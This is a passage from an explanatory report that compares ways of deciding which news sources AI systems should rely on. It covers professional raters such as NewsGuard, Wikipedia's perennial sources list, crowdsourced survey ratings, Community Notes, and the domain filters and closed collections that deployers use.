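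| Global Disinformation Index | Risk that a site spreads disinformation | Researchers and analysts, with some automated tools | Studies of more than 20 national markets, and a private exclusion list for advertising firms | Licence fees, foundations and, in the past, governments | It can ask for a review, but the exclusion list is not public |
| Journalism Trust Initiative | Whether an outlet follows set editorial and disclosure procedures | The outlet first, then an outside auditor | Some 2,000 participating outlets worldwide, of which a small share are certified | Reporters Without Borders, the European Union, foundations, audit fees | Yes, through the certifying body |

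AllSides doesn't rate accuracy, so an AI system couldn't use it to find accurate outlets, but could use it to check that a list of sources isn't all from one political side. The usual argument for professional ratings applies poorly to the Global Disinformation Index, since an outlet on a private list may not know that it is there.

The Journalism Trust Initiative, started by the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders, issues certificates instead of scores. An outlet answers standard questions about its owners, its editorial rules and how it handles mistakes, and publishes the answers. It can then pay an auditor to confirm that it has these procedures and follows them. The auditor doesn't decide whether the outlet's stories are true.

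Certification doesn't need a central judge of facts, because it assesses an outlet's procedures. An auditor can certify a newspaper in a country whose politics no American rater follows, and an outlet's opponents have less reason to suspect that the verdict is political. But an outlet with excellent procedures can still get a major story wrong, and a careful small paper may never have written its procedures down.

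NewsGuard combines the two approaches. A quarter of its points are for transparency, which an analyst can mostly check from the site's own pages, and the rest require reading the journalism. A written corrections policy earns no points. The analyst looks for at least one published correction a year, not counting those made only because of NewsGuard's review. The weekly paper that covers Dana Whitlock might have a good corrections policy and still lose 12.5 points because it had published no correction in the past year.

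A certificate would be enough to distinguish that weekly from a local-news lookalike with a hidden owner. It would be less helpful when two established papers contradict each other, because both might be certified. A score is at least meant to show which paper has the better record, though it can't show which is right about the library vote.

### How ratings reach AI systems

NewsGuard (2026) announced on May 12 that subscribers who install its browser extension can now see its ratings in ChatGPT and Gemini responses. The company mentions no agreement with OpenAI or Google. The extension adds a score beside each source the chatbot cites. If ChatGPT cites TASS, the Russian state news agency, the subscriber sees a score of 15 out of 100 and a warning.

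The extension doesn't affect which pages ChatGPT finds, reads or cites, so the subscriber learns of a bad source only after the answer has used it. It also can't show which better sources the system left out. It doesn't run in mobile browsers, so many of the people who use chatbots on a phone won't see its scores.

The record on licences to AI companies is contradictory. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that Microsoft was an early NewsGuard customer and built the ratings into its Edge browser. NewsGuard's *Microsoft's Copilot* (2024) describes a partnership that let Microsoft's chatbot draw on both the ratings and a database of false claims. Yet Skibinski later told the Washington Free Beacon that AI companies do not license NewsGuard's data on domestic news sites. He said the industry had only ever used FAILSafe, a product that covers Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources.

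Perhaps Copilot's access came with a wider Microsoft contract that Skibinski didn't count as a sale to the AI industry. The contract has ended. The Daily Wire's *Microsoft Told Ted Cruz It Had Nothing To Do With NewsGuard* reports that a Microsoft spokesman said the company had not renewed it. The Daily Wire is a conservative outlet that NewsGuard rates as unreliable.

Anthropic and Microsoft told the Free Beacon that they don't use NewsGuard's data to train their models, while OpenAI and Google didn't respond. A company could still use the ratings to filter search results, but Skibinski's account suggests that none does so for domestic news. In 2023 NewsGuard encouraged AI companies to train models on its full dataset. Skibinski now says that NewsGuard didn't understand model training very well at the time.

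So NewsGuard, the best-known professional rater, currently has almost no say in which domestic news sources the major chatbots use. Its own product is its only way to show what happens when it does have a say. In June 2026, it launched NewsGuard AI, a chatbot that answers only from about 12,000 approved sources, out of more than 36,000 that NewsGuard has rated (NewsGuard, 2026). The sources include newspapers, opinion sites, single-author newsletters, hospitals, universities and government websites.

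The system uses a commercial language model, which Skibinski declined to name. It searches the web and gives the model only articles from approved sources. NewsGuard says the system excludes sources that promote provably false claims, are run by a hostile foreign power, or score below 60. The rule on false claims would exclude the site described above, which fails on false content but still scores 60. The system also draws on a catalogue of 64,000 instances of false claims, so it can cite a debunking instead of repeating the claim.

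The service costs $6 a month after a free period, and NewsGuard promises half the revenue to the publishers it cites. Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries* that NewsGuard hasn't said how much a citation pays. The service expanded to France, Italy, Germany, Austria and the United Kingdom in September. Stelter reports in *This chatbot wants to solve AI’s news problem* that only two news sources asked to opt out, and that the chatbot does not read paywalled articles.

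A list of good sources doesn't guarantee good answers. The Washington Free Beacon's *A Media Watchdog Released An AI ‘Fact-Checker’* describes several factual errors, including the chatbot confusing a civil-rights lawyer with a sociologist of the same surname. When the newspaper asked how many sexes there are, the chatbot cited a personal essay in the Huffington Post, which NewsGuard rates at 87.5 out of 100. It didn't cite an opinion article by two biologists in the Wall Street Journal, which is rated 100. Skibinski said a paywall may have kept the article out.

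The Free Beacon is a critic and chose the questions, so its test doesn't show how often such things happen. But the example does show that a cut-off does little to determine which sources a chatbot uses. Once 12,000 sources have passed, the selection among them depends on ordinary search ranking and the language model, and developers control both in any other chatbot.

### What the rater sells

Critics object that a rater sells to the industries its judgements affect. NewsGuard reasonably replies that the outlets it reviews don't pay for their ratings. Credit-rating agencies, by contrast, take fees from the companies whose debt they grade, and that arrangement drew much of the blame for their generous ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The Journalism Trust Initiative is closer to the credit-rating model because the outlet pays its auditor, though the auditor must meet outside accreditation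 standards.

Advertisers have interests too. They mostly want to avoid embarrassment, and might prefer a rater that is too strict to one that is too lenient. NewsGuard (2024) responds that advertising agencies use its ratings to send more money to news sites, including many conservative ones. (The charge that the ratings lean left is a separate matter.)

The chatbot makes NewsGuard's position harder to defend. NewsGuard now sells answers, so it no longer has the separation of roles that its supporters value. It also has business partners among the outlets it rates. The Atlantic and the libertarian magazine Reason, for instance, have agreed to promote the chatbot, and selected partners receive half of the subscription revenue from the readers they bring in. An outlet still can't buy a rating, but a score of 60 now makes it eligible for a share of revenue, and NewsGuard has a financial reason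 to keep a well-known partner from falling below that score.

None of this shows that a partnership has changed a NewsGuard score. But the partnerships create the same kind of conflict of interest that a developer has with publishers whose content it licenses, and NewsGuard was supposed to have no such conflict. Separation and disclosure would help here too.

NewsGuard also audits chatbots made by companies it hopes to supply. Its *FAILSafe for AI* says the company created FAILSafe in response to its own audit, which found that leading AI tools repeated Russian propaganda 33% of the time. The download page for NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims, invites readers to contact the company about working together. In September, NewsGuard analysts reported that seven chatbots had cited partisan sites that look like local news outlets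 in 48% of 168 answers about elections. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) notes that NewsGuard sells labels meant to address that problem.

A company with a commercial motive can still be right, and outsiders can check its findings. NPR's propaganda test comes close to such a check, and the chatbots did better in it than NewsGuard's publicity would suggest. When NewsGuard launched its own chatbot, it said that leading chatbots spread false claims on controversial topics 35% of the time. In NPR's test, about a quarter of the answers did not fully debunk the propaganda.

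The two results are compatible, because NewsGuard's average also includes less-used products such as Inflection's Pi, and the questions and scoring differed. NPR's analysis is probably the better guide for someone deciding whether a chatbot needs ratings, because NPR doesn't sell them to AI companies.

### Outlets without a rating

NewsGuard chooses sites mainly by audience. It aims to cover the sources behind about 95% of online engagement with news in nine countries: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Austria, Australia and New Zealand. This is a sensible way to help the most readers with a limited staff, but it offers little to someone asking about a local election in Brazil or Indonesia. A user who asks in Portuguese or Indonesian will probably need sources that no NewsGuard analyst has read.

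Even in countries that a rating organisation covers, the gaps are likely to be in local news. In a guide to a search tool for schools, Microsoft told teachers that an unrated site isn't necessarily bad and may just have a smaller audience. A person can keep that in mind, but a chatbot limited to approved sources excludes an unrated newspaper along with the hoax sites.

NewsGuard tries to fill some of the gaps by rating small outlets that ask and quickly assessing unfamiliar sites when a suspicious story starts to spread. Its chatbot also draws on local news startups and local government websites, and the company advertises it as a source of updates from "last night's town board". For the question about Whitlock, the chatbot might well find the council's minutes, but it would find the weekly paper only if the paper had enough readers to attract an analyst or its editor had requested a rating.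 The chatbot would also exclude a newly launched lookalike, which is an advantage of the approach.

The criteria can also disadvantage outlets that work under threat. Some publications lose five points because they withhold their writers' names for fear of reprisals. NewsGuard admits this is a weakness, since an otherwise excellent newsroom in a dangerous place gets 95 instead of 100. Losing five points won't keep such a newsroom out of the chatbot, but a system that ranked sources strictly by score would put it below a competitor in a safer place.

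Wider coverage would be expensive, because the remaining 5% of engagement is probably spread over many small sites. The Journalism Trust Initiative avoids some of the cost by letting outlets anywhere apply, but a two-person newspaper may not have time for the paperwork. A developer that licensed any of these ratings would still have to decide how to treat unrated sites.

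## The case for open communities and ordinary people

AI developers and rating companies have business dealings that could affect how they judge outlets. Volunteers and survey respondents mostly don't, which is one argument for letting the public decide. Another is that a judgement about whom to believe affects everyone, so no company should make it alone.

People who hold this view disagree about how the public should decide. Wikipedia's editors think people should decide which sources to trust through a debate that anyone can join and later read. Some psychologists have tested the simpler idea of asking a cross-section of the population how much they trust each outlet and averaging the answers.

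### How Wikipedia's editors rate a source

Wikipedia articles are supposed to rest on reliable published sources, and its volunteers argue constantly about which sources qualify. In 2018, editors of the English edition started the perennial sources list to record the results of recurring arguments. Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* page describes the list as a summary of past discussions, not a policy. The list covers only sources that editors have raised repeatedly, so it has several hundred entries, far fewer than NewsGuard has.

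An argument about a source usually starts on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard, a public discussion page. One editor asks about the source, often for a single claim in a single article, and others reply. An editor who wants a general ruling opens a *request for comment*, a formal question to the whole community that typically stays open for about a month. Someone who took no part then weighs the arguments against Wikipedia's written policies, rather than simply counting votes, and closes the discussion with a short statement of what the participants agreed on. The statement and the full discussion stay in a public archive, so an outlet with a bad rating can read every argument that led to it.

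The list sorts sources into five categories.

| Category | What it means for an editor | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Can normally cite it for facts | The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, The Daily Telegraph |
| Marginally reliable | Should decide case by case, because the community reached no consensus or attached conditions | National Review, Salon, Newsweek since 2013 |
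| Generally unreliable | Should normally avoid it, and never use it for facts about a living person | The Daily Wire, The Federalist, Daily Kos |
| Deprecated | Can cite it for its own opinions or uncontroversial facts about itself, but generally not for anything else | Daily Mail, Newsmax, Occupy Democrats, Grokipedia |
| Blacklisted | Can't save an edit that links to it | Breitbart, Infowars, The Points Guy |

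Wikipedia's deprecated sources page describes blacklisting as a separate mechanism, which editors use mainly against spam. A site can be blacklisted because people kept planting links to it, regardless of the quality of its articles. A developer who converted the five categories into five descending source weights would therefore be mixing judgements about reliability with judgements about spam.

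Editors can also revise a rating. In 2019 they deprecated a batch of outlets associated with Russian disinformation, including the television channel 112 Ukraine. According to the perennial sources list, someone later pointed out that nobody had discussed 112 Ukraine by name. After a second request for comment in 2020, editors changed its rating to the milder "generally unreliable".

### Four disputed ratings

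In February 2017 Wikipedia's editors decided to stop using the Daily Mail, a British tabloid, as a source in most cases, citing its "reputation for poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication". Opponents replied that the paper was reliable on some subjects and may have been more reliable in the past. An editorial in The Times attributed the decision to dislike of the Mail's opinions, while Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales defended it, saying the paper ran untrue stories. The editors confirmed the decision in 2018.

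In a 2023 exchange, preserved in the noticeboard's *Archive 404*, one editor recalled that people had wanted something stronger than "generally unreliable" because of evidence of invented quotations. Another explained that if a better outlet, such as the BBC, repeats a story from the Mail, editors can cite that outlet because it has put its own reputation behind the claim. An AI search tool could follow the same rule, though it would rely on the second outlet having checked the story rather than just copied it.

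The arguments over Fox News have lasted much longer. In 2010 the editors judged it politically biased but generally reliable, treating bias and reliability as separate questions. In July 2020 they advised caution with its coverage of politics and science. They objected to its playing down of the COVID-19 pandemic, its climate coverage, and its false reports of British "no-go zones" for non-Muslims. In 2022 they rated it marginally reliable on those subjects and said it shouldn't be used for exceptional claims. By June 2024 they rated it generally unreliable on both. The rating doesn't cover other subjects or local Fox stations.

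More than 100 editors have taken part in these debates, which run to hundreds of thousands of words. The slow pace suggests that nobody decided hastily, but letting people reopen a question indefinitely also favours whichever side can keep arguing longer.

Wikipedia's editors rate CNET, a technology news site, separately for three periods. They consider it generally reliable before October 2020, when the marketing company Red Ventures bought it. They reached no consensus on the next two years. They rate it generally unreliable from November 2022 because it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI. An AI system ought to trust a CNET laptop review from 2015 more than a CNET article on mortgages from 2023, and it could do so using the dates in Wikipedia's entry but not using a single current score.

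The most bitter dispute was over the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. Beginning in April 2024, 120 editors argued for two months over its reliability, considering separately its work on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, its work on antisemitism, and its database of hate symbols. They found it generally unreliable on the conflict, including where antisemitism and the conflict overlap. They found it roughly reliable on antisemitism where Israel and Zionism aren't involved, and reliable on basic facts about hate symbols but not on their history.

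An administrator who assessed the discussion wrote that there was substantial evidence that the ADL had acted as a pro-Israel advocacy group and published misinformation without retracting it. Editors also objected that the ADL had begun to count some pro-Palestinian protests as antisemitic incidents. The ADL said the downgrade was part of a campaign to delegitimise it, and more than 40 Jewish organisations protested. Dov Waxman, a professor of Israel studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, worried about what would happen if journalists began to ignore the ADL's data while antisemitism was rising.

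The community's defenders replied that headlines about a ban had misreported a narrow decision, since editors can still cite the ADL on hate groups and American extremism. That is a fair response to the headlines but a weaker one to Waxman, because counting antisemitic incidents since 2023 requires deciding which protests about Israel to include, and the editors ruled out relying on the ADL for that judgment.

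A rating has large practical effects. Aitolkyn Baigutanova and colleagues reported in 2023 that the median lifespan of a citation fell by more than two-thirds after editors deprecated or blacklisted its source.

### The critics' case

Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia with Wales, has made the fullest argument against the list. In *Abolish source blacklists*, he says that editors treat the list as policy while denying that it is, and that it favours the left. His main objection is that if only a disfavoured outlet has a story, Wikipedia leaves it out or dismisses it, sometimes for years. His examples include the laptop of Joe Biden's son Hunter, which the New York Post reported on in 2020, and the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Sanger would scrap the list, let editors cite far more widely, and have articles state who holds each controversial view.

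Editors have argued about this among themselves. In December 2021, in the noticeboard's *Archive 365*, one wrote that if a fact belongs in the encyclopedia, a reliable outlet will probably have published it too. Another was furious that a colleague had deleted a deprecated source on sight, which the rules don't require. The first editor's point is a good one for an encyclopedia, which has time to wait for confirmation. An AI system would lose more by ignoring an outlet that is usually wrong but happens to be first, because it has to answer questions about this morning's news right away.

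Hoft (2026), in *Wikipedia Prohibits Content From 97% of Conservative News Websites*, found that Wikipedia's editors allow 37 of 75 left-leaning outlets and two of 75 right-leaning ones. Hoft runs The Gateway Pundit, a site the editors have deprecated, and his site chose which outlets to count. The figures can't show whether the gap comes from political prejudice or a real difference in accuracy. Editors have also acted against left-wing outlets, such as Occupy Democrats, which they deprecated in 2018 according to Wikipedia's perennial sources list.

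### Who turns up

English Wikipedia has roughly 40,000 editors who make at least five edits a month, and they are disproportionately white and male. The 120 who debated the ADL's reliability made up about 0.3% of them. Most use pseudonyms, so outsiders can't check their expertise or interests.

Sanger says that most conservatives who worked on political topics have left in disgust. Sverrir Steinsson, a political scientist who admires Wikipedia, describes much the same departure. He says that editors more sympathetic to conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and conservatism kept losing disputes and gradually left, which made the encyclopedia more accurate. Both can be right, because a group may get better at rejecting false claims while becoming less able to notice when it has wrongly rejected a true one. But a developer who adopted the list as representing the public's view would be adopting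 the view of the editors who stayed.

Bringing the missing people back is hard because Wikipedia forbids *canvassing*, or recruiting outsiders to sway a discussion. In June 2026 Sanger proposed a group within Wikipedia called WikiProject Intellectual Diversity and promoted it to his 90,000 followers on X. Bri, Smallbones and colleagues (2026) report in *An exclusive club* that the community banned him on June 22. The editor who closed the discussion found general agreement that Sanger had canvassed and wasn't there to build an encyclopedia, and noted widespread concern that he had encouraged people to expose editors' identities. Milder penalties, such as keeping him out of policy debates, had significant support but no consensus.

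Sanger denies canvassing. In Bandler's *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’* (2026), he calls Wikipedia a "mob-rule anarchy". One editor who commented on the report by Bri and colleagues thought the community had punished Sanger for what it feared he might do. Another said they had voted for the ban because he posed a credible threat to individual editors. An editor writing in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* says that proposing the project wasn't an offence in itself, and that the rule against canvassing protects open discussions from crowds recruited elsewhere.

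Some such rule is necessary, because without one whoever had the most followers could set the ratings. But the rule also makes an imbalance hard to correct quickly, since any effort to recruit one political side will look like an attempt to pack the vote.

### Pressure on the list since 2025

The list has attracted political attention partly because of AI. In October 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia. The committee's *Chairman Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Left-Wing Ideological Bias on Wikipedia* presents the letter as a warning about how the encyclopedia's bias affects AI systems. Cruz also asked how the Foundation decides each source's category, according to the Washington Examiner's *Cruz presses Wikipedia to address concerns ‘systemic bias’ is promoting left-wing ideology*.

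The Foundation doesn't make the community's decisions on sources. One of its lawyers told Brodkin (2025), in *Ted Cruz doesn’t seem to understand Wikipedia, lawyer for Wikimedia says*, that much of the letter rested on misunderstandings. A year earlier, when the ADL was at issue, the Foundation had also said that it does not intervene in these decisions. This makes the list hard for a government to capture, because no executive can order a change. But an outlet harmed by a mistaken rating can hold nobody responsible except a shifting group of pseudonymous volunteers.

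Other officials had written earlier that year. The Wikipedian's *Wikipedia Got a Letter from the Government the Other Day* describes how Ed Martin, then the acting US attorney in Washington, questioned the Foundation's tax-exempt status and asked about its relationships with AI companies. The criticism came from both parties. A letter published by the office of Rep. Wasserman Schultz (2025), a Florida Democrat, raised concerns about antisemitism and coordinated editing. It noted that Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected editors, had just barred eight people from articles on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Those bans show that the community polices itself, but also that some of the people working on its most contested subject had behaved badly.

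In August 2025 two House Republicans, James Comer and Nancy Mace, opened an inquiry into bias on Wikipedia. Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus ‘Bias’ Complaints* (2025) argues that Congress has no constitutional power to investigate a private website's editorial choices, and objects that the inquiry would doxx editors by exposing their identities against their wishes. The same fear had arisen in January 2025, when the Forward, a Jewish American newspaper, reported that the conservative Heritage Foundation had drawn up plans to identify pseudonymous editors whom it accused of abusing their position.

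Editors have since deprecated and blacklisted Heritage, giving doxxing as a reason, according to Particle.news' *Cruz Demands Answers From Wikimedia on Alleged Bias and Coordinated Antisemitic Edits*. They may well have been right to protect themselves from links to a hostile organisation's site. But the entry then reflects a security decision as well as a judgement of Heritage's research, and someone who sees only the label "blacklisted" won't know that.

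Conservative critics call Wikipedia's whole source list an "effective blacklist of right-leaning outlets" (Olohan, 2025, *Wikipedia Co-Founder Jimmy Wales Defends Blacklist Previously Exposed by MRC*). If the pressure makes volunteers afraid of exposure, fewer will join disputes about sources, and the group that decides will become smaller and less representative.

### Other languages, and whether AI developers use the list

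The ratings apply only to the English Wikipedia. Each language edition has its own editors and standards. The Persian edition relies heavily on Iranian state media. In 2022 a European Union team that tracks Russian disinformation found the Russian, Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese editions citing pro-Russian sites that the English edition had blacklisted. Openly run communities can therefore reach very different answers depending on who speaks the language and how many of them volunteer.

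Wikipedia's perennial sources list influences AI indirectly. Developers train their models on Wikipedia, and chatbots often cite it. When editors decide which outlets can support a Wikipedia article, they affect what a model learns, even if the model is never given the ratings. No major AI developer has said publicly that it loads the list into a search product or uses it to filter results.

A developer could use the list directly, since it is public and free, but would have to respect the qualifications attached to its ratings. The New York Post's rating is milder for entertainment than for other news, and Rolling Stone's is harsher for politically sensitive subjects. A program that used only the colour of the label would lose these distinctions, which make the ratings better than a single score. The list also wouldn't help a voter who asks about Dana Whitlock, because the town's weekly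 paper and the lookalike have presumably never come up on the noticeboard.

### Asking ordinary people

Surveys avoid the problem of self-selected participants, because the organiser chooses whom to ask. Facebook drew criticism when it announced a plan in January 2018 to let its users rate news sources, according to MIT News. The obvious fear was that people would give high ratings to sources that agreed with their politics.

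Pennycook and Rand tested this in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019) with two samples of about 1,000 Americans each. Participants said whether they knew each of 60 sources and how much they trusted it. The sources were mainstream outlets, hyper-partisan sites (which cover real events misleadingly) and sites that publish outright fabrications. Pennycook and Rand then averaged the Democrats' and Republicans' ratings separately and weighted the two averages equally. If Democrats give a site an average of 4 and Republicans an average of 2, its balanced rating is 3, regardless of how many people from each party took the survey.

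On this measure, every mainstream source but one scored higher than every hyper-partisan or fabricating site in both samples. The balanced ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. Republicans distinguished less sharply between good and bad sites than Democrats did, mainly because they trusted mainstream outlets less, not because they trusted the bad sites more.

The 0.90 is less impressive than it looks. There were only eight fact-checkers, and Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, points out that most of the agreement came from both groups giving very low marks to the bad sites. The two groups disagreed much more about mainstream outlets. So a public survey could help an AI system avoid fabricated news, but it would be a poor guide to whether the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal is more careful.

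### Whether people vote strategically

Participants in an academic survey have little reason to lie, but they might answer differently if their answers decided what other people saw. Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Will the crowd game the algorithm?*, had 984 Americans each rate 30 websites from a pool of 89. They told half of the participants that the overall results would go to Facebook, to help more people see content from trusted sites.

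The Facebook announcement made almost no difference to how well people told good sites from bad. The balanced ratings had a correlation of 0.868 with the fact-checkers' ratings among people who hadn't heard the announcement, and 0.877 among those who had. Democrats' and Republicans' ratings moved slightly further apart, which suggests that some people were rating strategically. But the two sides did it about equally, so the effects cancelled out in the average.

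Epstein and colleagues admit that people might take a real platform's survey more seriously, and that exaggerated ratings cancel out only if both sides exaggerate to the same degree. Organised groups would also have a much stronger motive to exaggerate than paid survey participants. The researchers propose inviting raters at random, as pollsters do, and accepting no volunteers. A campaign would then have to get large numbers of its supporters invited. This seems a good defence, but Wikipedia can't adopt it without giving up the principle that anyone may take part.

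Surveys are also cheap. The panel company charged about a dollar per participant, so an average of about 330 ratings for each of the 89 sites cost roughly $1,000 in total. Professional raters could also use a balanced panel as a check on their own partisan bias.

### Outlets nobody has heard of

A serious weakness of lay ratings is that people tend to distrust outlets they don't know. Participants in the 2020 experiment recognised only about 30% of the sites they saw and overwhelmingly distrusted the rest. Fabricating sites deserved their low ratings, but they got them partly because few people had heard of them. On a five-point scale, mainstream sites scored about 0.74 points higher than the others. When Epstein and colleagues took familiarity into account, the gap shrank by more than half, to 0.34, though some real discernment remained.

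Pennycook and Rand found that leaving out raters who didn't know an outlet dramatically reduced the crowd's accuracy. People who know a fabricating site have often gone there because they like it. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Republicans who knew the hyper-partisan sites in the 2019 surveys trusted them slightly more than mainstream ones, with average scores of 0.45 and 0.40. Democrats still trusted mainstream outlets more, by 0.57 to 0.38.

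Survey raters would therefore give a low score to the weekly paper that covers Whitlock, because almost nobody outside the town has heard of it. They would also give the lookalike a low score, unless its name reminded them of a real newspaper. Surveying only the townspeople would help, because they are more likely to know the paper, but a small town might not have enough raters from each party.

Epstein and colleagues suggest showing raters some sample articles first, or having them judge individual articles without knowing the source and using the results to score the outlet. There is good evidence for part of this. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* found that when small, politically balanced groups of lay people judged articles, they agreed with fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Rating articles would cost more than rating outlets,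 since an outlet publishes many articles. Raters who don't know the source also can't know how Whitlock voted, so they would probably accept an invented vote in a plausible local report.

### Counting only agreement between opposing camps

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, offers another way to handle partisanship. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The system doesn't ask anyone's party. It works out each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, using a formula that X has published. In words, the formula is:

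*predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)*

The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings. If only one camp likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for its popularity and the helpfulness term stays low. Viewpoint can't explain the ratings of a note that both camps like, so the helpfulness term has to rise. X publishes notes whose helpfulness term passes a fixed threshold.

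The same arithmetic could score outlets. Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two newspapers from 0 to 1. The left gives the first paper 0.9 and the right gives it 0.1, while everyone gives the second 0.7. A simple average puts the first paper ahead, at 0.74, because the left has more raters. The Community Notes method would attribute the first paper's popularity to the raters' viewpoint and put the second ahead. Pennycook and Rand's balanced average would also put the second ahead, because it gives the first paper 0.5. The Community Notes method's main advantage is that it can find the camps by itself, which matters in countries where politics doesn't divide neatly into two parties.

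The closest published tests concern notes on single posts. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* supports the claim in its title. In *Trust the crowd*, an experiment with 102 people, Phan Vu and Saling (2026) found that crowd and expert fact-checks both made participants less confident in false claims. People seem willing to accept a crowd's verdict, but neither study tested whether a crowd can rate a whole outlet, such as a newspaper.

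*References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) reports that users rated notes as more helpful when the notes cited politically unbiased sources. This suggests that opposing camps agree at least somewhat on which sources are fair. A developer could try to identify those sources by counting how often each outlet appears in notes that both camps accept. But the resulting list would favour outlets that are useful for correcting viral posts, and it would contain few small local papers.

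A strict requirement for agreement could also exclude accurate outlets, a problem that balanced averages mostly avoid. Most proposed notes on X never reach the required level of agreement, and many politically prominent outlets might not either. Republicans in the surveys distrusted much of the mainstream press, including outlets that fact-checkers rated highly. If one camp's distrust were enough to keep an outlet out, a party could disqualify an accurate newspaper by persuading its supporters to dislike it.

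## The case for users and deploying organisations, and how approved-source lists work

AI developers, rating companies and volunteer editors tend to set one standard for everybody, but people use AI systems for different work. A hospital that builds a tool for its doctors may want answers drawn only from medical journals and drug regulators. A reporter looking into a health rumour has to read the forums where people are spreading it. A low shared rating for those forums would help the hospital but hinder the reporter.

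The alternative is to let users, and the deployers that build services for them, choose the sources. Supporters argue that the people closest to a question know best what counts as evidence for it. Deployers are also accountable for the result, because patients who get bad advice from a hospital's chatbot will blame the hospital. And if thousands of organisations choose separately, none of them controls what everyone reads. A library that wrongly leaves a newspaper off its list affects only its own readers, whereas the same mistake by a large AI developer could affect hundreds of millions of people.

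Even one person may judge the same source differently from one answer to the next. In the Icelandic test of answers about the European Union, a reviewer objected to a source in one answer and accepted it in another. In a comment that Einarsson and colleagues reproduce, the reviewer explained that the source was poor evidence for facts but suitable for showing what the public was debating.

Some users have asked for this kind of control. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Add ability for users to include trusted reference websites*, one user complained that individuals couldn't make ChatGPT rely on authoritative medical sources and proposed a setting for naming trusted sites such as PubMed, an index of medical research.

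The argument about spreading power is weaker if the choosers copy one another. Making a list takes work, so many deployers will probably use an existing one. The Icelandic service took its list from a fact-checking site that a doctoral student had built. If a few ready-made lists became standard, the people who maintain them would have much the same power as a rating company, possibly with less scrutiny.

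### Limits and preferences

Users and deployers can already choose sources in several ways. The table lists the main ones, based on OpenAI's *Web search* and *Deep research in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Server tools* and Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*.

| Control | Who sets it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's domain filter | The programmer building a product | Limits search to as many as 100 websites, or excludes as many as 100 |
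| Anthropic's domain filter | The programmer building a product | Limits search to listed websites or excludes them, but not both in one request |
| Sites list in ChatGPT's deep research, which writes long reports | The user | Limits research to the listed sites, or gives them more weight if the user also allows a full web search |
| Google's Preferred Sources | The user | Labels links to chosen sites in AI answers |
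| List in the system prompt | The developer or deployer | Asks the model to prefer or avoid certain sites |
| Closed collection | The deployer | Gives the model only documents that the deployer has selected and stored |

The most important difference between approved-source lists is whether software enforces them. A domain filter keeps unlisted websites out of the search results, so the model can't use them however relevant they look. A list in the system prompt doesn't change the results and relies on the model to follow it. Deep research offers both options through one switch, which users could easily overlook.

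OpenAI illustrates its filter with a question about semaglutide, a diabetes drug. The sample code allows five medical sites, including PubMed and the World Health Organization, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. A hospital might well start from a list like that.

Enforcement can have gaps, though. Anthropic's search filter accepts entries for part of a website, so a deployer could block a newspaper's opinion section and keep its news. But the separate tool that opens pages checks only the domain, so entries that name a section don't affect it. An administrator trying to restrict search can also fill in the wrong list. Anthropic says the list of allowed network hosts in Claude's apps restricts which pages Claude can fetch but doesn't apply to web search.

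In the OpenAI forum post *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a programmer reported that blocked websites had appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests. Someone who replied couldn't reproduce the problem, and the programmer didn't see it again in two or three later runs. A single report is weak evidence of a fault, but it is a good reason to check. Checking is fairly easy because OpenAI's search tool can return every address the model consulted, including those it didn't cite.

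Large organisations may want one list for everybody. Anthropic has let an organisation set a central list that individual requests can narrow but not widen. A hospital could use this to stop a department from adding a supplement seller to its sources, while still letting a children's ward limit its tool to paediatric sites.

Approved-source lists are also limited in size. OpenAI's limit of 100 entries would suit a hospital but couldn't cover a country's local newspapers. Perplexity's filter takes only 20, according to documentation from TanStack, which makes programming tools. A filter also can't add anything to the search index. If the weekly paper that covers Dana Whitlock blocks the search crawler, putting it on an allow-list won't make it appear in the results.

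Google's Preferred Sources gives users much less control than a filter would. Google's *Preferred Sources is now available in all languages* (2026) says the setting was originally meant to show chosen sites more often in Top Stories, the news box in ordinary search results. When Google brought it to AI Overviews and AI Mode in May 2026, it promised labels that make links to those sites easier to spot, but not that the model would rely on those sites when writing the answer. Any website that publishes fresh content is eligible, so Whitlock's voter could choose the lookalike as easily as the weekly paper.

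### Closed collections

A closed collection is stricter than a filter because the model doesn't search the web at all. One of the largest public examples is GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other British government services. It officially launched in the government's phone app on May 14, 2026 (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026).

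*GOV.UK Chat*, a record published by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes how the system works. The team started with more than 700,000 pages and kept about 100,000, mainly by removing types of document likely to contain personal data. Software splits the remaining pages into sections and finds those closest in meaning to the question. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) adds that staff reviewed every type of document on the site and gave some types more weight than others. The model then has to answer from the selected sections and cite the pages it used.

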